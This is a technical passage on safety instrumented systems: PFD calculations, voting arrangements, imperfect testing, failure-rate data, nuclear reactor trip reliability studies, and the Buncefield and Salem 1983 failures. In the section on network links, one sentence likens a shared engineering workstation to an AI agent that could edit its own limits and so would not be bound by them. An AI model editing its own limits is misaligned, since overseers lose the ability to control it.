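With three channels, designers can have the reactor trip when any two signal a trip. One channel can then give a false signal without stopping the reactor, or fail to signal without leaving it unprotected. The table assumes that channels are tested yearly, that false signals are repaired within three days, and that common causes account for 10 per cent of dangerous failures and 10 per cent of spurious ones.

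| Arrangement | Average PFD | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0088 | one in 10 years |
| Either of two | 0.00096 | one in about 5 years |
| Both of two | 0.017 | one in about 100 years |
| Two of three | 0.0011 | one in about 100 years |

Two-out-of-three voting is slightly less safe than one-out-of-two, because three different pairs of channels can fail together instead of one, but it makes spurious trips about 20 times rarer. If the false signals were fully independent, two would coincide less than once in 2,000 years. Shared causes limit this benefit too, such as a dip in the power supply that can make all three channels trip at once.

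The 10 per cent share is somewhat low for three channels, since the trip fails if a single cause disables any two of them. The 61508 Association explains that IEC 61508 increases the common-cause factor by half for this arrangement. That would raise the PFD in the table from 0.0011 to 0.0015, which is still well within the reactor's target.

With three sensors, the logic solver can also compare their readings continuously and use the middle one, which a single faulty sensor hardly affects. An average would shift towards the faulty reading. With only two sensors, a disagreement does not show which one is wrong.

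### Adding up a whole function

Plants often use voting for the sensors but not the valves, because a third large valve is expensive and takes up space. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) then has to be calculated separately for the sensors, the logic solver and the valves. The PFD of the whole function is roughly the sum of the three, since a failure in any part stops the function from working.

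The 61508 Association calculates the reliability of a system that protects a pipeline from high pressure. The system trips when two of its three pressure sensors detect high pressure. Its logic solver has duplicated processors and outputs, and either of two valves can stop the flow. With yearly tests, the sensors contribute 0.00024 to the probability of failure on demand, the logic solver 0.000002 and the valves 0.00105. The total is 0.00129, a risk reduction factor of 777. The valves account for about 80% of the total and the logic solver for less than 0.2%, so buying a better logic solver would be a waste of money.

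This calculation treats every proof test as perfect. A typical valve test involves closing the valve, timing the closure and inspecting the valve's condition. It does not reveal internal leakage through the closed valve, which accounts for 15 per cent of failures in the industry data that the Association uses. The test therefore finds only 85 per cent of the hidden faults, and the rest remain until someone restores the valve to as-new condition.

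The Association repeated the calculation, assuming realistic tests on all three parts and using the higher common-cause factor for voting. The figure it used for the valves corresponds to an overhaul every ten years. The risk reduction factor fell to 295, which is still SIL 2 but less than half the protection given by the first calculation.

Imperfect testing is even more serious for the reactor's single channel. If half-yearly tests find 85 per cent of the hidden faults and an overhaul every ten years removes the rest, the PFD is 0.017 instead of 0.0044. The faults that the tests cannot find contribute 0.013 on their own, so even daily tests would not bring the PFD down to the target. Adding a leak test would help far more than testing more often.

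### Failures that nobody can calculate

All these figures concern random hardware failures, which result from wear, corrosion and similar degradation. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but across many valves such failures occur at a roughly steady rate.

A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, the software, the manufacturing or the way people operate and maintain the equipment. It recurs whenever the same conditions recur, until someone removes the cause. Replacing the failed part with an identical one usually doesn't help. If an engineer enters 110 °C instead of 100 °C as the trip setting in both of the reactor's channels, both will act too late on every demand. If the mistake is also in the specification, proof tests won't reveal it, because the channels will trip at 110 °C as specified.

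Software faults are systematic and can stay hidden for years. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), teaching material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes engineers' doubts in the 1980s, when programmable controllers began to replace relays. One was that a software fault might appear only under particular operating conditions.

The Bureau of Indian Standards text defines safety integrity as including both random and systematic failures, and notes that the systematic part "cannot usually be quantified". The calculated PFD therefore covers only some of the ways a trip can fail, although field records may include a few systematic failures that technicians logged as ordinary breakdowns.

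The omission has more effect when the calculated PFD is low. If one trip in 500 contains a design mistake that completely disables it, this adds 0.002 to the PFD. The PFD of the reactor's single channel, tested half-yearly, would rise from 0.0044 to 0.0064, while that of the duplicated channel would rise from 0.00096 to about 0.003, three times the calculated value. So a calculated PFD in the SIL 3 or SIL 4 range is much weaker evidence of real performance than one in the SIL 1 range.

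IEC 61511 does not allow a claimed PFD below 0.00001 for any single safety function, even if the hardware calculation gives a lower figure. Multiplying the results for two systems can also overstate their reliability. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance gives the example of two identical systems that each reduce risk by a factor of about 3,300. Multiplying these gives a factor of 10 million, which ignores the possibility that both systems contain the same mistake in the specification or the program. Pairing one of them with a simple relay system of a different design, which reduces risk by a factor of 130, gives a factor of about 430,000 in theory. The true figure is somewhat lower because the two systems still share some causes of failure.

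### Doubtful failure rates

The random-failure part of the calculation is only as accurate as the failure rate, λ, used in it. Engineers take this rate from manufacturers' certificates, industry handbooks or their own plant's records. A handbook rate may come mainly from valves in clean gas, while the valve on the reactor handles a liquid that leaves deposits.

Dangerous failures are also rare enough that one plant's records may contain only one or two. Suppose a plant has run 20 similar valves for five years and found one dangerous failure, a rate of 1.1 per million hours. The 2003 edition calls for enough experience to support the claimed rate with at least 70 per cent confidence, and at that confidence the true rate could be as high as 2.8 per million hours. With half-yearly tests, the lower rate gives the valve a PFD of 0.0025 and the higher rate gives 0.0061, so whether the valve meets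 the reactor's target depends on which rate is used.

The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance treats this correction as generally unimportant compared with the other uncertainties in the calculation. That is reasonable for a record with ten failures, where the correction is about 25 per cent, but less so for a record with one failure, where it is a factor of 2.4.

Derbyshire had seen companies claim failure rates without evidence of their source. He reported that the second edition requires them to justify their data more strictly. A company that relies on its own experience of a device must now record the device's exact version and, if the device changes, assess whether that experience still applies.

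### What the standard requires besides a number

IEC 61511 compensates for these weaknesses with requirements that apply even when the calculated PFD is low enough. One is a minimum amount of spare hardware. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, this allows for the assumptions made in a design and the uncertainty in failure rates. In the 2003 edition, sensors and valves normally had to tolerate one dangerous fault in a SIL 2 function and two in a SIL 3 function. Designers could reduce each number by one for simple devices with a good record. Despite its PFD of 0.0044, the reactor's single channel would therefore have needed a second sensor and a second valve unless the existing devices qualified for that reduction.

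According to Derbyshire, the second edition replaced these minimums with a method from IEC 61508 that relies on reliability data from users. The method allows a single channel at SIL 2 where demands are infrequent, which makes the quality of that data more important.

The standard regulates how people do the work to prevent systematic failures. Companies must specify each function, use competent staff, check each stage of the design against the specification, and control changes. The standard also restricts the technology. Under the 2003 edition, for example, a company must have a general-purpose programmable controller formally assessed before using it in a SIL 2 function. The assessment covers tests with deliberately inserted faults, and the device may not use artificial intelligence or reconfigure itself while running.

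Nobody can convert the work done against systematic faults into a probability. Lundteigen describes the aim as making the effect of these faults negligible, but no calculation shows whether a company has achieved this. For application programs in restricted languages, the 2003 edition sets the same development requirements for SIL 1, 2 and 3, because its drafters found that engineers used much the same methods at all three levels.

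Independent assessors therefore have to judge whether the procedures and design decisions were adequate, whereas auditors check whether staff followed the procedures. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance acknowledges that this judgement is subjective and suggests detailed checklists to make assessments more consistent. A company without its own independent experts may have to bring in an outside organisation.

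Once the plant is running, its staff must compare the failure rates they find with those the designers assumed. A single channel with 2 dangerous failures per million hours fails about once in 57 years, so one reactor's record can't confirm the figure. A company with 40 such channels should find about 0.7 failures a year. If its proof tests reveal three in one year, the assumed rate is probably too low, because if it were correct, the chance of three or more failures in a year would be only about 3 per cent.

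These comparisons depend on tests being done carefully and on time. Derbyshire notes that under the second edition companies must monitor the quality and consistency of their proof tests and have a procedure for reviewing any test they postpone. Delaying a half-yearly test to a full year would return the reactor's PFD to 0.0088.

If the equipment turns out to be less reliable than expected, the company can replace it, redesign the function or test it more often. If the channel's true rate were 4 failures per million hours, testing every three months would bring the PFD back to 0.0044, as long as the tests found all the faults.

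## How protective systems have performed in service

A single plant rarely has enough failures to check its calculations against, but an industry that pools its records may have enough. The best public records come from American nuclear power stations, whose owners must report unplanned trips of running reactors to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### Counting failed trips

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory studied these records for the NRC and published the results in the NUREG/CR-5500 series of reports. The volume on Westinghouse reactors covers 1984 to 1995. These reactors had 1,845 unplanned trips in that time, and the protective system as a whole never failed.

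A record without failures does not mean that the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is zero. The researchers used a standard statistical method that in effect adds half a failure and one demand to the record:

0.5 ÷ 1,846 = 0.00027

This is about one failure in 3,700 demands, and the true figure could plausibly be as high as one in 1,000. Technicians also tested the system regularly, and the researchers estimate they did so 3,262 times. Counting each test as a demand lowers the PFD to 0.000098, or about one in 10,000.

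Both estimates depend mainly on the number of demands. If the same equipment had gone through twice as many trips without failing, the first estimate would have halved. The researchers thought both were too high, and used another method to arrive at 0.000022. Confirming that figure with 95 per cent confidence from whole-system demands alone would require about 136,000 consecutive trips and tests without a failure, which would take about 320 years at the rate of 1984 to 1995.

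### Working up from the components

Individual components fail often enough to be counted, so the researchers estimated the probability of each failure from plant records. They drew up a fault tree, which sets out the combinations of component failures that would stop the control rods from dropping. They treated the system as failed if ten or more of the reactor's 40 to 60 rod assemblies did not go fully into the core.

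The table gives some of the results. A bistable is a device that switches when a reading crosses the trip setting. Each trip breaker has two coils that can open it, one by losing current and the other by receiving it.

| Component | Failures, including doubtful ones | Demands | Estimated PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor | 3 | 5,832 | 0.00012 |
| Pressure signal processor | 14 | 38,115 | 0.00016 |
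| Temperature-difference processor | 36 | 3,157 | 0.0048 |
| Bistable | 44 | 56,235 | 0.00075 |
| Breaker coil that acts on loss of current | 2 | 9,856 | 0.00025 |
| Breaker coil that needs current | 8 | 13,048 | 0.00058 |
| Breaker mechanism | 0 | 13,546 | 0.000037 |

The reports did not always make clear whether a component had completely lost its function. The researchers gave the doubtful cases less weight, so the last column is not simply failures divided by demands.

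The temperature-difference processor failed about once in 200 demands, but one failure does not disable the trip. Three of the four channels have to fail before the system misses a high reading, and in most upsets at least two other quantities would also trip the reactor.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* uses about 15,000 records to estimate the whole system's probability of failure on demand (PFD) at 22 in a million, with a plausible range of about 6 to 57 in a million. In a chemical plant, a safety function with this PFD would be SIL 4.

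Common-cause failures account for about 95 per cent of the total. The chance that enough identical components would fail together was only 0.2 to 4 per cent of the chance that one would fail, well below the 10 per cent assumed for the example reactor's trip in the previous section. Common-cause failures still dominate because several independent failures at the same moment are far rarer.

Nearly half of the total comes from one pair of circuit boards, which send the trip command to the two breakers. In 1989, maintenance work at one plant disabled both boards during a shutdown, and staff found the fault before restarting the reactor. The manufacturer has since changed the design. The manual trip button bypasses these boards, so counting the operator's use of it reduces the estimate from 22 to 5.5 failures per million demands.

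### Three suppliers compared

The Laboratory made similar estimates for two other American suppliers. In both studies, it estimated the operator's contribution by assuming that the operator fails to press the button one time in a hundred.

| Supplier | Period | Failures per million demands, automatic trip only | With an operator | Share from common causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | 1984–1995 | 22 | 5.5 | about 95% |
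| General Electric | 1984–1995 | 5.8 | 2.6 | nearly 100% |
| Combustion Engineering | 1984–1998 | 6.5 to 7.5 | 1.6 to 5.7 | about 99% |

The automatic systems in the last two rows have higher estimated reliability than IEC 61511 lets a company claim for any single safety function. These estimates deserve some caution because they depend on how often many components fail together, and the researchers had few such events to work from. The standard limits what a company can claim for the same reason.

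A study's starting year also affects its estimate of how reliable a protective system is. In 1980, 76 of the 185 control rods at the Browns Ferry 3 reactor failed to insert fully, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *General Electric Reactor Protection System Executive Summary*. The piping that collects water from the rod drives during a trip had drained poorly. The General Electric study covers only later years, and the Westinghouse study likewise begins after the trip breakers failed at the Salem plant in 1983.

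Leaving these events out is reasonable when the estimate is for equipment that has since been modified. But a single failure among the 1,845 Westinghouse trips would have tripled the first estimate, from 0.00027 to 0.00081. An estimate of how well a new design will perform before its first serious fault is discovered should probably include the early failures.

General Electric reactors have backup valves that can help insert the control rods, but owners did not have to report failures of these valves to the database the researchers used. The researchers assumed that the backup valves were as reliable as the main ones and that plants tested them every 18 months, and they recommended checking both assumptions.

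Most plants had calculated their own PFDs before these studies. The Westinghouse plants' figures and other earlier estimates ranged from about 1 to 100 failures per million demands, which includes the new estimate of 22. In most of these estimates, the trip breakers were the main weakness. In the new study, they contributed less than 10 per cent of the automatic system's PFD, partly because plants had improved the breakers and their maintenance after Salem. The earlier estimates were therefore a poor guide to which part needed attention next.

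### How the faults came to light

Idaho National Laboratory's *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* reports that staff found failures mainly through tests and routine tours of the plant, and that only two were found when a reactor needed to trip. Across all suppliers, about 80 per cent of common-cause events came from ordinary wear or from parts drifting out of specification. Most left the equipment degraded but still able to work.

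Regular testing can find gradual faults of this kind before they affect all the channels. In 1984, one such fault, an unsuitable seat material, affected every valve that starts rod insertion at a General Electric reactor. Two similar events in 1994 affected fewer valves. The researchers believed testing a tenth of the rods every four months had helped to find such problems early.

These results apply mainly to older equipment. About 15 per cent of the Westinghouse systems had digital signal processing, and the rest of each of those systems was largely unchanged. Liu, Ma and Lane examined more recent American records of digital control and protection equipment. They concluded that its reliability is still hard to quantify because operating experience is limited, plants classify failures inconsistently, and the usual risk models represent the links between hardware and software poorly.

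### Reactors now trip less often

Johnson and Ma (2023), in *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, counted 46 events that led to or accompanied unplanned reactor trips in 2020, 42 in 2021 and 41 in 2022. These figures include automatic trips and trips that operators started, and one trip can appear in more than one category. The United States had about 92 power reactors in 2022, or less than one event for every two reactors that year. Westinghouse reactors averaged 3.4 unplanned trips per reactor-year from 1984 to 1995.

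NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a more recent but unofficial tally, shows a peak of 69 scrams (rapid reactor shutdowns) in 2013, an average of 41 a year over the last five full years, and 19 so far in 2026.

Johnson and Ma count spurious trips as "general transients", together with turbine trips, manual trips and other events that do not directly impair cooling after shutdown. There were 34 general transients in 2022, so the average reactor had at most one spurious trip every 2.7 years, and probably far fewer.

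Fewer trips mean less wear and less lost production, but they provide less evidence about the protective system. At 41 trips a year, the American fleet would take 45 years to match the 1,845 trips in the Westinghouse study. Engineers therefore depend increasingly on tests, which usually check the system in sections and under milder conditions than those in a real accident.

### Test results from oil and gas

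Chemical companies publish much less. The US process safety rule requires them to investigate serious incidents and near misses and keep the reports for five years, but they do not have to publish how often their trips worked.

Norway's offshore industry is more open. Its safety regulator, Havtil, runs a yearly risk survey called RNNP, in which companies report how often they tested equipment such as gas detectors and shutdown valves, and how many of those tests failed.

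The fraction of valves that fail these tests is about twice the average PFD, because hidden faults are most common just before a test. If 2 valves in 100 fail the test, the average PFD is about 0.01, provided the test detects every fault and nobody has freed a sticking valve just beforehand.

Havtil reported that risk trends in 2025 were stable or improving on nearly all of the survey's main indicators. Its director general, Sigve Knudsen, warned against complacency because serious incidents still occur, including a worker's death at the Mongstad onshore plant that year. The overall trend covers far more than protective equipment, so an engineer can't use it to judge whether a particular shutdown valve will close.

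Engineers use failure rates such as those in *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), a handbook from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. It draws on a review of some 30,000 maintenance notifications from the Norwegian petroleum industry. Since the 2013 edition, SINTEF has expanded the data, updated the common-cause factors, and separated the rates for several sensors and valves by size, measuring principle and the fluid they handle.

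An average failure rate can differ greatly from the rate for valves in a particular service. If 90 valves in clean gas each had 1 dangerous failure per million hours, and 10 valves in dirty liquid each had 10, the average would be 1.9. A designer who used that average for a valve in dirty liquid would underestimate its failure rate about fivefold. The thesis *Modified Failure Rates for Safety Instrumented Systems based on Operational Experience* found strong relationships in field data between the reliability of shutdown valves and some of their characteristics and operating conditions.

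Analysts also have to decide how to count a device that fails repeatedly. Suppose 100 valves have 10 failures in a year, 6 of them in one valve with the wrong spring. Without that valve, the rate falls from 10 failures per 100 valve-years to about 4. The lower figure is a fair estimate for a correctly fitted valve, but a real plant will also have some badly fitted ones. If a handbook leaves those out, its users should expect a somewhat higher failure rate in service than it lists.

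The oil and gas case study *Operational data-driven prediction for failure rates of equipment in safety instrumented systems* treats the designers' failure rates as assumptions to check against operating data. SINTEF has published guidelines for this, including procedures for recalculating the rates and adjusting the test intervals to match. These methods depend on staff recording faults when they find them.

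### Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, was filling with petrol. The official account is *Buncefield* (2011) by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British bodies that jointly regulate major industrial hazards.

The tank had a gauge that showed staff how full it was. A separate high-level switch, set above the alarm levels, was supposed to sound a final alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

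At Buncefield, the gauge on a petrol tank stuck, so staff had no warning that the level was still rising. The tank's high-level switch did not respond when the petrol reached it. Just before 6 a.m. on 11 December, petrol began to spill from vents in the tank's roof, according to IFSEC Global's *Poor maintenance and safety management caused Buncefield fire, report finds*. The vapour formed a cloud and exploded, and the fire burned for five days.

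The gauge had stuck repeatedly since maintenance on the tank in August. ThisWeekinFM, summarising the official report, wrote that neither the site's managers nor the maintenance contractors responded effectively. A gauge that sticks four times in four months, to take an invented figure, fails 12 times a year, which is 120 times the rate of once in 10 years assumed for the example reactor's controller. Not every fault would occur while the tank was nearly full, but the site was relying on its high-level switch far more than a designer would normally expect.

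Technicians could test this type of switch by moving a lever, without overfilling the tank. It needed a padlock to hold the lever in its working position afterwards. Tank 912's switch had no padlock and could not work. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011), the supplier had not communicated that the padlock was essential.

*CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2016) shows that the depot gave its requirements for the trip system to a contractor, Motherwell, which ordered the switch from the manufacturer, TAV. TAV designed the switch on the assumption that technicians would replace the padlock after every test. The people at the depot had to know this for the switch to work, but they did not deal with TAV directly.

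There had been other warnings. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, reports that tanks had operated for months without working high-level switches and that the site had fitted the new type without formally reviewing the change. The switch passed maintenance tests, but operating staff said it did not work. Staff had stopped logging the regular faults. The maintenance contractor had scored well in a recent performance evaluation, which assessed whether its workers wore the right protective equipment.

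A standard PFD calculation assumes that a safety function works after it passes a test. At Buncefield, the test itself could leave the switch disabled. If one test in 50 did this and the fault lasted until the next test, the PFD would rise by 0.02, however often the switch was tested. For the example reactor's channel, the PFD would rise from 0.0044 to about 0.024. Having a second person check the lever and padlock after each test would help far more than buying a better switch.

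HSE's *Buncefield response* records that investigators secured convictions against five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs. The main investigation board finished its work in 2008 but could not then disclose everything about the underlying causes, as MacDonald, a senior official of the Competent Authority, explained when the fuller account appeared. Other depots with similar switches therefore waited more than five years for the complete published explanation, although regulators worked with the industry on improvements in the meantime.

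### Successes that nobody reports

Published accidents are a poor basis for estimating how often protective systems fail, because they leave out the occasions when the systems worked. If the switch on Tank 912 had worked, the valves would have closed and few people outside the depot would have heard about it. Suppose one industry's trips fail on 0.5 per cent of 10,000 demands and another's fail on 5 per cent of 1,000. Each industry has 50 failed trips, so accident reports alone would not show that the first industry's trips fail a tenth as often.

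Accident reports show how trips fail. Buncefield alone shows that a test can disable a switch, and a collection of accidents, such as the one Britain's Health and Safety Executive sorted by cause, can show which mistakes recur. To work out how common those mistakes are, an analyst also needs to know how many demands and tests went well.

Records of ordinary faults also have gaps. When staff stop logging faults, as they did at Buncefield, the database makes the equipment look more reliable than it is. Even the American nuclear data are incomplete. One of the main databases stopped including control rod failures in March 1994, and the researchers did not know when each Westinghouse plant had switched from monthly to quarterly testing of its channels.

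Not every successful trip prevents an accident, so the 1,845 Westinghouse trips do not show how many accidents were avoided. Trip settings leave a margin before any harm occurs, and in many cases an operator, a relief valve or the controller itself would have corrected the problem in time.

A fair comparison would need similar plants running with and without protective systems, which no regulator would allow at a hazardous plant. Comparing old plants with new ones helps little because their materials, procedures and training also changed. Engineers can use layer of protection analysis to estimate how many accidents the systems prevented, but its probabilities come largely from the same kind of calculation they want to check.

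## Keeping the protective system separate from the controller

In the American reactor studies, nearly all of the estimated failure probability came from single causes that disable several components together. A single cause does more harm if it both upsets the process and disables the trip, because the trip is then certain to fail when it is needed. Engineers separate the protective system from the controller mainly to prevent this.

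Suppose the reactor that overheats had only one temperature sensor for both the controller and the trip, and the sensor began to read 25 °C low. With the vessel at 80 °C, the controller would receive a reading of 55 °C and close the cooling valve to warm the contents. The temperature would climb past 100 °C, but the trip would receive a reading of 75 °C and do nothing.

If the sensor fails this way once in 50 years and the relief valve fails one time in 100, the vessel bursts at a rate of 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 per year. The rate from this fault alone is 40 times the company's tolerable frequency. If the trip has its own sensor and a PFD of 0.005, the rate falls to 0.000001 per year. More frequent proof tests would hardly reduce the risk from a shared sensor, because the fault causes the upset soon after it appears.

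### What the two systems can share

IEC 61511 does not allow a device to be part of a safety function if the device's failure would upset the controller and so create a demand on that function, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. Most plants avoid the need for this analysis for sensors by installing a separate one for the safety function.

A second large valve is expensive, so designers are tempted to have the trip close the valve that the controller already uses. Staff are likely to notice if a control valve sticks, because it moves all day. But if it sticks open, the same fault can overfeed the reactor and prevent the trip from stopping the flow. Many control valves also leak when closed. A common compromise is to install a separate shut-off valve and have the trip close both. Analysts then don't count the control valve as protection against any accident that it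 could start.

Sharing a power supply adds little risk where a loss of power trips the plant, but much more where the protective action needs electricity. If one supply runs both the normal cooling pump and the emergency pump, its failure stops the first and prevents the second from starting. Compressed air has a similar weakness, since dirt or moisture in a shared supply can make many valves sluggish at once.

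The first edition of IEC 61511 required each field device to have its own wiring to the logic solver. The second edition dropped this requirement, and Derbyshire expects the effect to be negligible because reliability calculations have never counted the wiring as a cause of failure. This argument is weak, since leaving a fault out of a calculation does not prevent it. A better argument is that a cut cable usually trips the plant. Where several devices send digital messages along one cable, designers need to ensure that the logic solver also trips the plant when the messages stop.

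Network links to the protective system matter more than its cabling. A link that only carries readings from the protective system to the operators' screens adds little risk. If it also carries commands the other way, someone may be able to change the trip settings from any computer on the network. A similar risk arises when the protective system and the controller share an engineering workstation, the computer on which engineers write and load programs. Whoever controls that workstation can change both systems, much as an AI agent that could edit its own limits would not be bound by them.

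The two systems usually share maintenance staff too, which is hard to avoid in a small plant. To keep one mistake from affecting both temperature sensors, technicians can calibrate them on different days and against different reference thermometers, at little cost.

### How much credit an ordinary controller can earn

A controller can act as a protection layer. On the example reactor, a separate control loop with its own sensor might cut back the feed at 95 °C, before the trip acts. Companies seldom build controllers to IEC 61511's requirements for protective systems, so the standard caps the risk reduction they can claim for an ordinary controller at a factor of 10 (a PFD of 0.1). According to Derbyshire, the first edition required the claim to be less than 10, and the second allows exactly 10, which engineers were already claiming.

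The second edition also lets a company count at most one of these controller layers against an event the controller started, and at most two against any other event.

Take a controller fault and a stopped cooling pump, each of which causes a runaway once in 10 years. With a relief valve that has a PFD of 0.01, the vessel would burst without a trip at these rates:

- after a controller fault, with one controller layer: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year
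- after a pump failure, with two controller layers: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year

The total is 0.00011 per year. The trip's required PFD is then 0.000005 ÷ 0.00011, or about 0.045, compared with 0.0025 if the company claims no controller layers. Claiming them lowers the trip's requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 1. Without a limit on the number of layers, a team could keep adding control loops to the calculation until the reactor seemed to need no trip.

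A standby controller that takes over when the main one fails does not normally count as a separate layer of protection, because the two usually share a rack, firmware and the mechanism that switches between them.

Under the 2003 edition, analysts also may not assume a dangerous failure rate for the controller below one per 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years, unless the controller meets the standard. The example's rate of once in 10 years is close to that limit.

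### Sharing sensors in a reactor

The NRC's General Design Criteria set minimum requirements for the design of American reactors. Criterion 24 requires the protection and control systems to be separate enough that if one control component, or one component the two systems share, fails, the remaining protective equipment still meets all the requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence.

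A protective system can be separate from the controller and still share sensors with it. Many pressurised-water reactors use the same sensors for protection and control, and pass the signal to the controller through an isolation device, which prevents an electrical fault on the control side from reaching the protective system.

Isolation does not help if the sensor itself is wrong. Suppose a shared pressure sensor fails, and the controller responds by driving up the real pressure. That sensor's channel cannot detect the high pressure. The American standard for reactor protection, IEEE 279, and its successor, IEEE 603, require designers to assume that a second channel then fails at random. A system with three channels would have only one left, too few for a two-out-of-three trip to act, while a system with four would have the two it needs. A reactor that shares sensors may therefore need an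 extra channel for each quantity those sensors measure.

### Salem, February 1983

Extra channels are useless if the breakers they operate do not open, as happened twice in four days at Salem 1, a Westinghouse reactor in New Jersey.

On 22 February 1983, operators had brought the reactor to 20 per cent power during startup when part of the plant lost electricity in a switch between transformers. Water levels fell rapidly in the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The protective system detected this and signalled a trip, but neither of the two trip breakers opened. According to the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, the operators tripped the reactor by hand about 3 seconds later because the levels were falling.

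Plant staff investigated the manual trip and missed the failed automatic one, so they restarted the reactor with the same faulty breakers. On 25 February, at 12 per cent power, a low level again produced a trip signal and both breakers stayed closed. This time the operators tripped the reactor after 25 seconds, though *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* gives about 30 seconds. An NRC team arrived the next day, and its questions led the owner to re-examine the computer printout from 22 February, which showed that the breakers had failed then too.

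Opening either of the two breakers would have shut down the reactor. The automatic signal operated only the device in each breaker that acts on loss of current, and the latch on that device had jammed in both breakers. A design that relies on cutting the current is safe only if the mechanism then moves. The operators succeeded partly because their manual button also operated a different device, which acts on receiving current, and this opened the breakers.

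*Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983), the NRC staff's review, attributed the failure mainly to excessive wear, made worse by poor lubrication and maintenance. The plant had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them. One breaker at the neighbouring Salem 2 had failed a test in August 1982, and another failed to open during a real trip there in January 1983. Technicians then cleaned, lubricated and adjusted the devices on Salem 1 under a Westinghouse representative's supervision. But the work orders classed the job as unrelated to safety, so it received no quality review, and the work did not follow Westinghouse's latest recommendations. Both breakers worked on 20 February, two days before they failed.

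Testing may have added to the wear. Staff tested the automatic device on each breaker every two months and also opened and closed the breakers weekly using the other device. The NRC's list of possible causes included more frequent operation than the designers intended, and the agency later rejected the owner's proposal to continue the weekly tests.

Neither breaker depended on the controller. They failed together because they were the same model with the same history of neglect. In the NRC analysis, the usual failure probability for the first breaker is 0.0015, and if it has failed, the second has a 19 per cent chance of failing too. Both therefore fail together about once in 3,500 demands. If their failures were independent, the figure would be about once in 440,000.

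Both events were mild because the reactor was at low power. The NRC still estimated a 0.0023 (about 1 in 430) chance of core damage for each, assuming that operators in this position fail to trip the reactor one time in ten. The restart evaluation found that after a loss of feedwater, the pressure would stay within design limits if Salem's operators tripped the turbine within about a minute and a half, even if the reactor did not trip.

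The NRC's *Issue 75* lists the changes the agency then required at other plants. At Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox reactors, the automatic signal now has to operate both devices in each breaker. All owners had to test such alternative trip features separately, because testing two devices together can produce a pass when only one works. They also had to find the cause of every unplanned shutdown before restarting. The NRC had sent plants notices about closely related breaker problems in 1977, 1979 and 1981, so better information alone would probably not have prevented the failures.

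### A second way to stop the reaction

The NRC calls an event like Salem an anticipated transient without scram (ATWS). This is an upset that engineers expect during a plant's life (the transient), after which the reactor fails to shut down rapidly (the scram). *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram* (Dircks, 1983) gives the loss of feedwater or of outside electricity as examples of such transients.

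Regulators had worried about this since the mid-1960s. In an early estimate, NRC staff put the frequency of ATWS events with potentially serious consequences at about 2 in 10,000 per reactor-year, or about one every 50 years for 100 reactors. They wanted the frequency to be 200 times lower. The staff considered requiring a second, independent scram system, but nobody had proposed a completely acceptable design, so they recommended equipment to limit the consequences instead. The industry supplied various estimates of how often a trip would fail. In correspondence after Salem, the NRC said its staff recognised substantial uncertainties in these calculations and had kept working on the problem because of the probabilities calculated.

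The final rule, 10 CFR 50.62 (*Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*), dates from June 1984. It sets different requirements for different types of reactor.

| Reactor type | Required equipment |
|---|---|
| All pressurised-water reactors | A diverse system that trips the turbine and starts the auxiliary or emergency feedwater |
| Those made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox | In addition, a diverse scram system that cuts power to the control rods |
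| Boiling-water reactors | A diverse system for inserting the rods, a system that injects a boron solution, and an automatic trip of the coolant recirculation pumps |

The owner of Waterford 3, a Combustion Engineering plant in Louisiana, had to provide a diverse scram, turbine trip and feedwater start, according to Waterford Steam Electric Station's *Compliance with 10CFR50.62 Reduction of Risk from Anticipated Transients Without Scram Events* (1988). "Diverse" means that the equipment works differently from the normal trip system, so the same fault is unlikely to disable both.

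Tripping the turbine reduces the amount of steam leaving the steam generators, so their remaining water lasts longer. It normally also slows the chain reaction, though only indirectly, because the reactor's coolant heats up and becomes less dense. This slowing effect varies with the state of the core. Some time before 22 February, hotter coolant would have sped up the reaction in Salem 1 when all rods were withdrawn. The NRC noted that if the slowing effect had been too weak and the reactor above 25 per cent power, the pressure might have exceeded the 3,200 psi (about 220 bar) limit used in its analysis.

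In boiling-water reactors, the injected boron absorbs neutrons, so it can stop the reaction even if the rods have jammed. Until the boron takes effect, tripping the recirculation pumps slows the reaction by leaving more steam bubbles in the core. The boron system must be at least as effective as injecting 86 gallons (about 325 litres) a minute of 13 per cent sodium pentaborate solution into a vessel 251 inches (6.4 metres) across.

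The rule permits the diverse equipment to share some parts with the normal trip system. Most of it has to be independent only from the sensor output onwards, so it can use the same sensors. The diverse scram system also drops the same control rods. Westinghouse reactors do not need a diverse scram system, even though Salem was one. They rely on the improved breakers, the turbine trip and the feedwater.

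The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* calls the rule "too little, too late", because other measures had already reduced the hazard by 1984. The criticism of the delay is fair, but a diverse system also gives some protection against faults that engineers have not found, which repairs to breakers do not address.

### Software that fails in every channel

When the owner of a reactor replaces the relays in its protective system with computers, the system's four channels usually run the same program. If the program mishandles an unusual combination of readings, all four may fail at the same time, however well the designers have separated the cabinets and cables.

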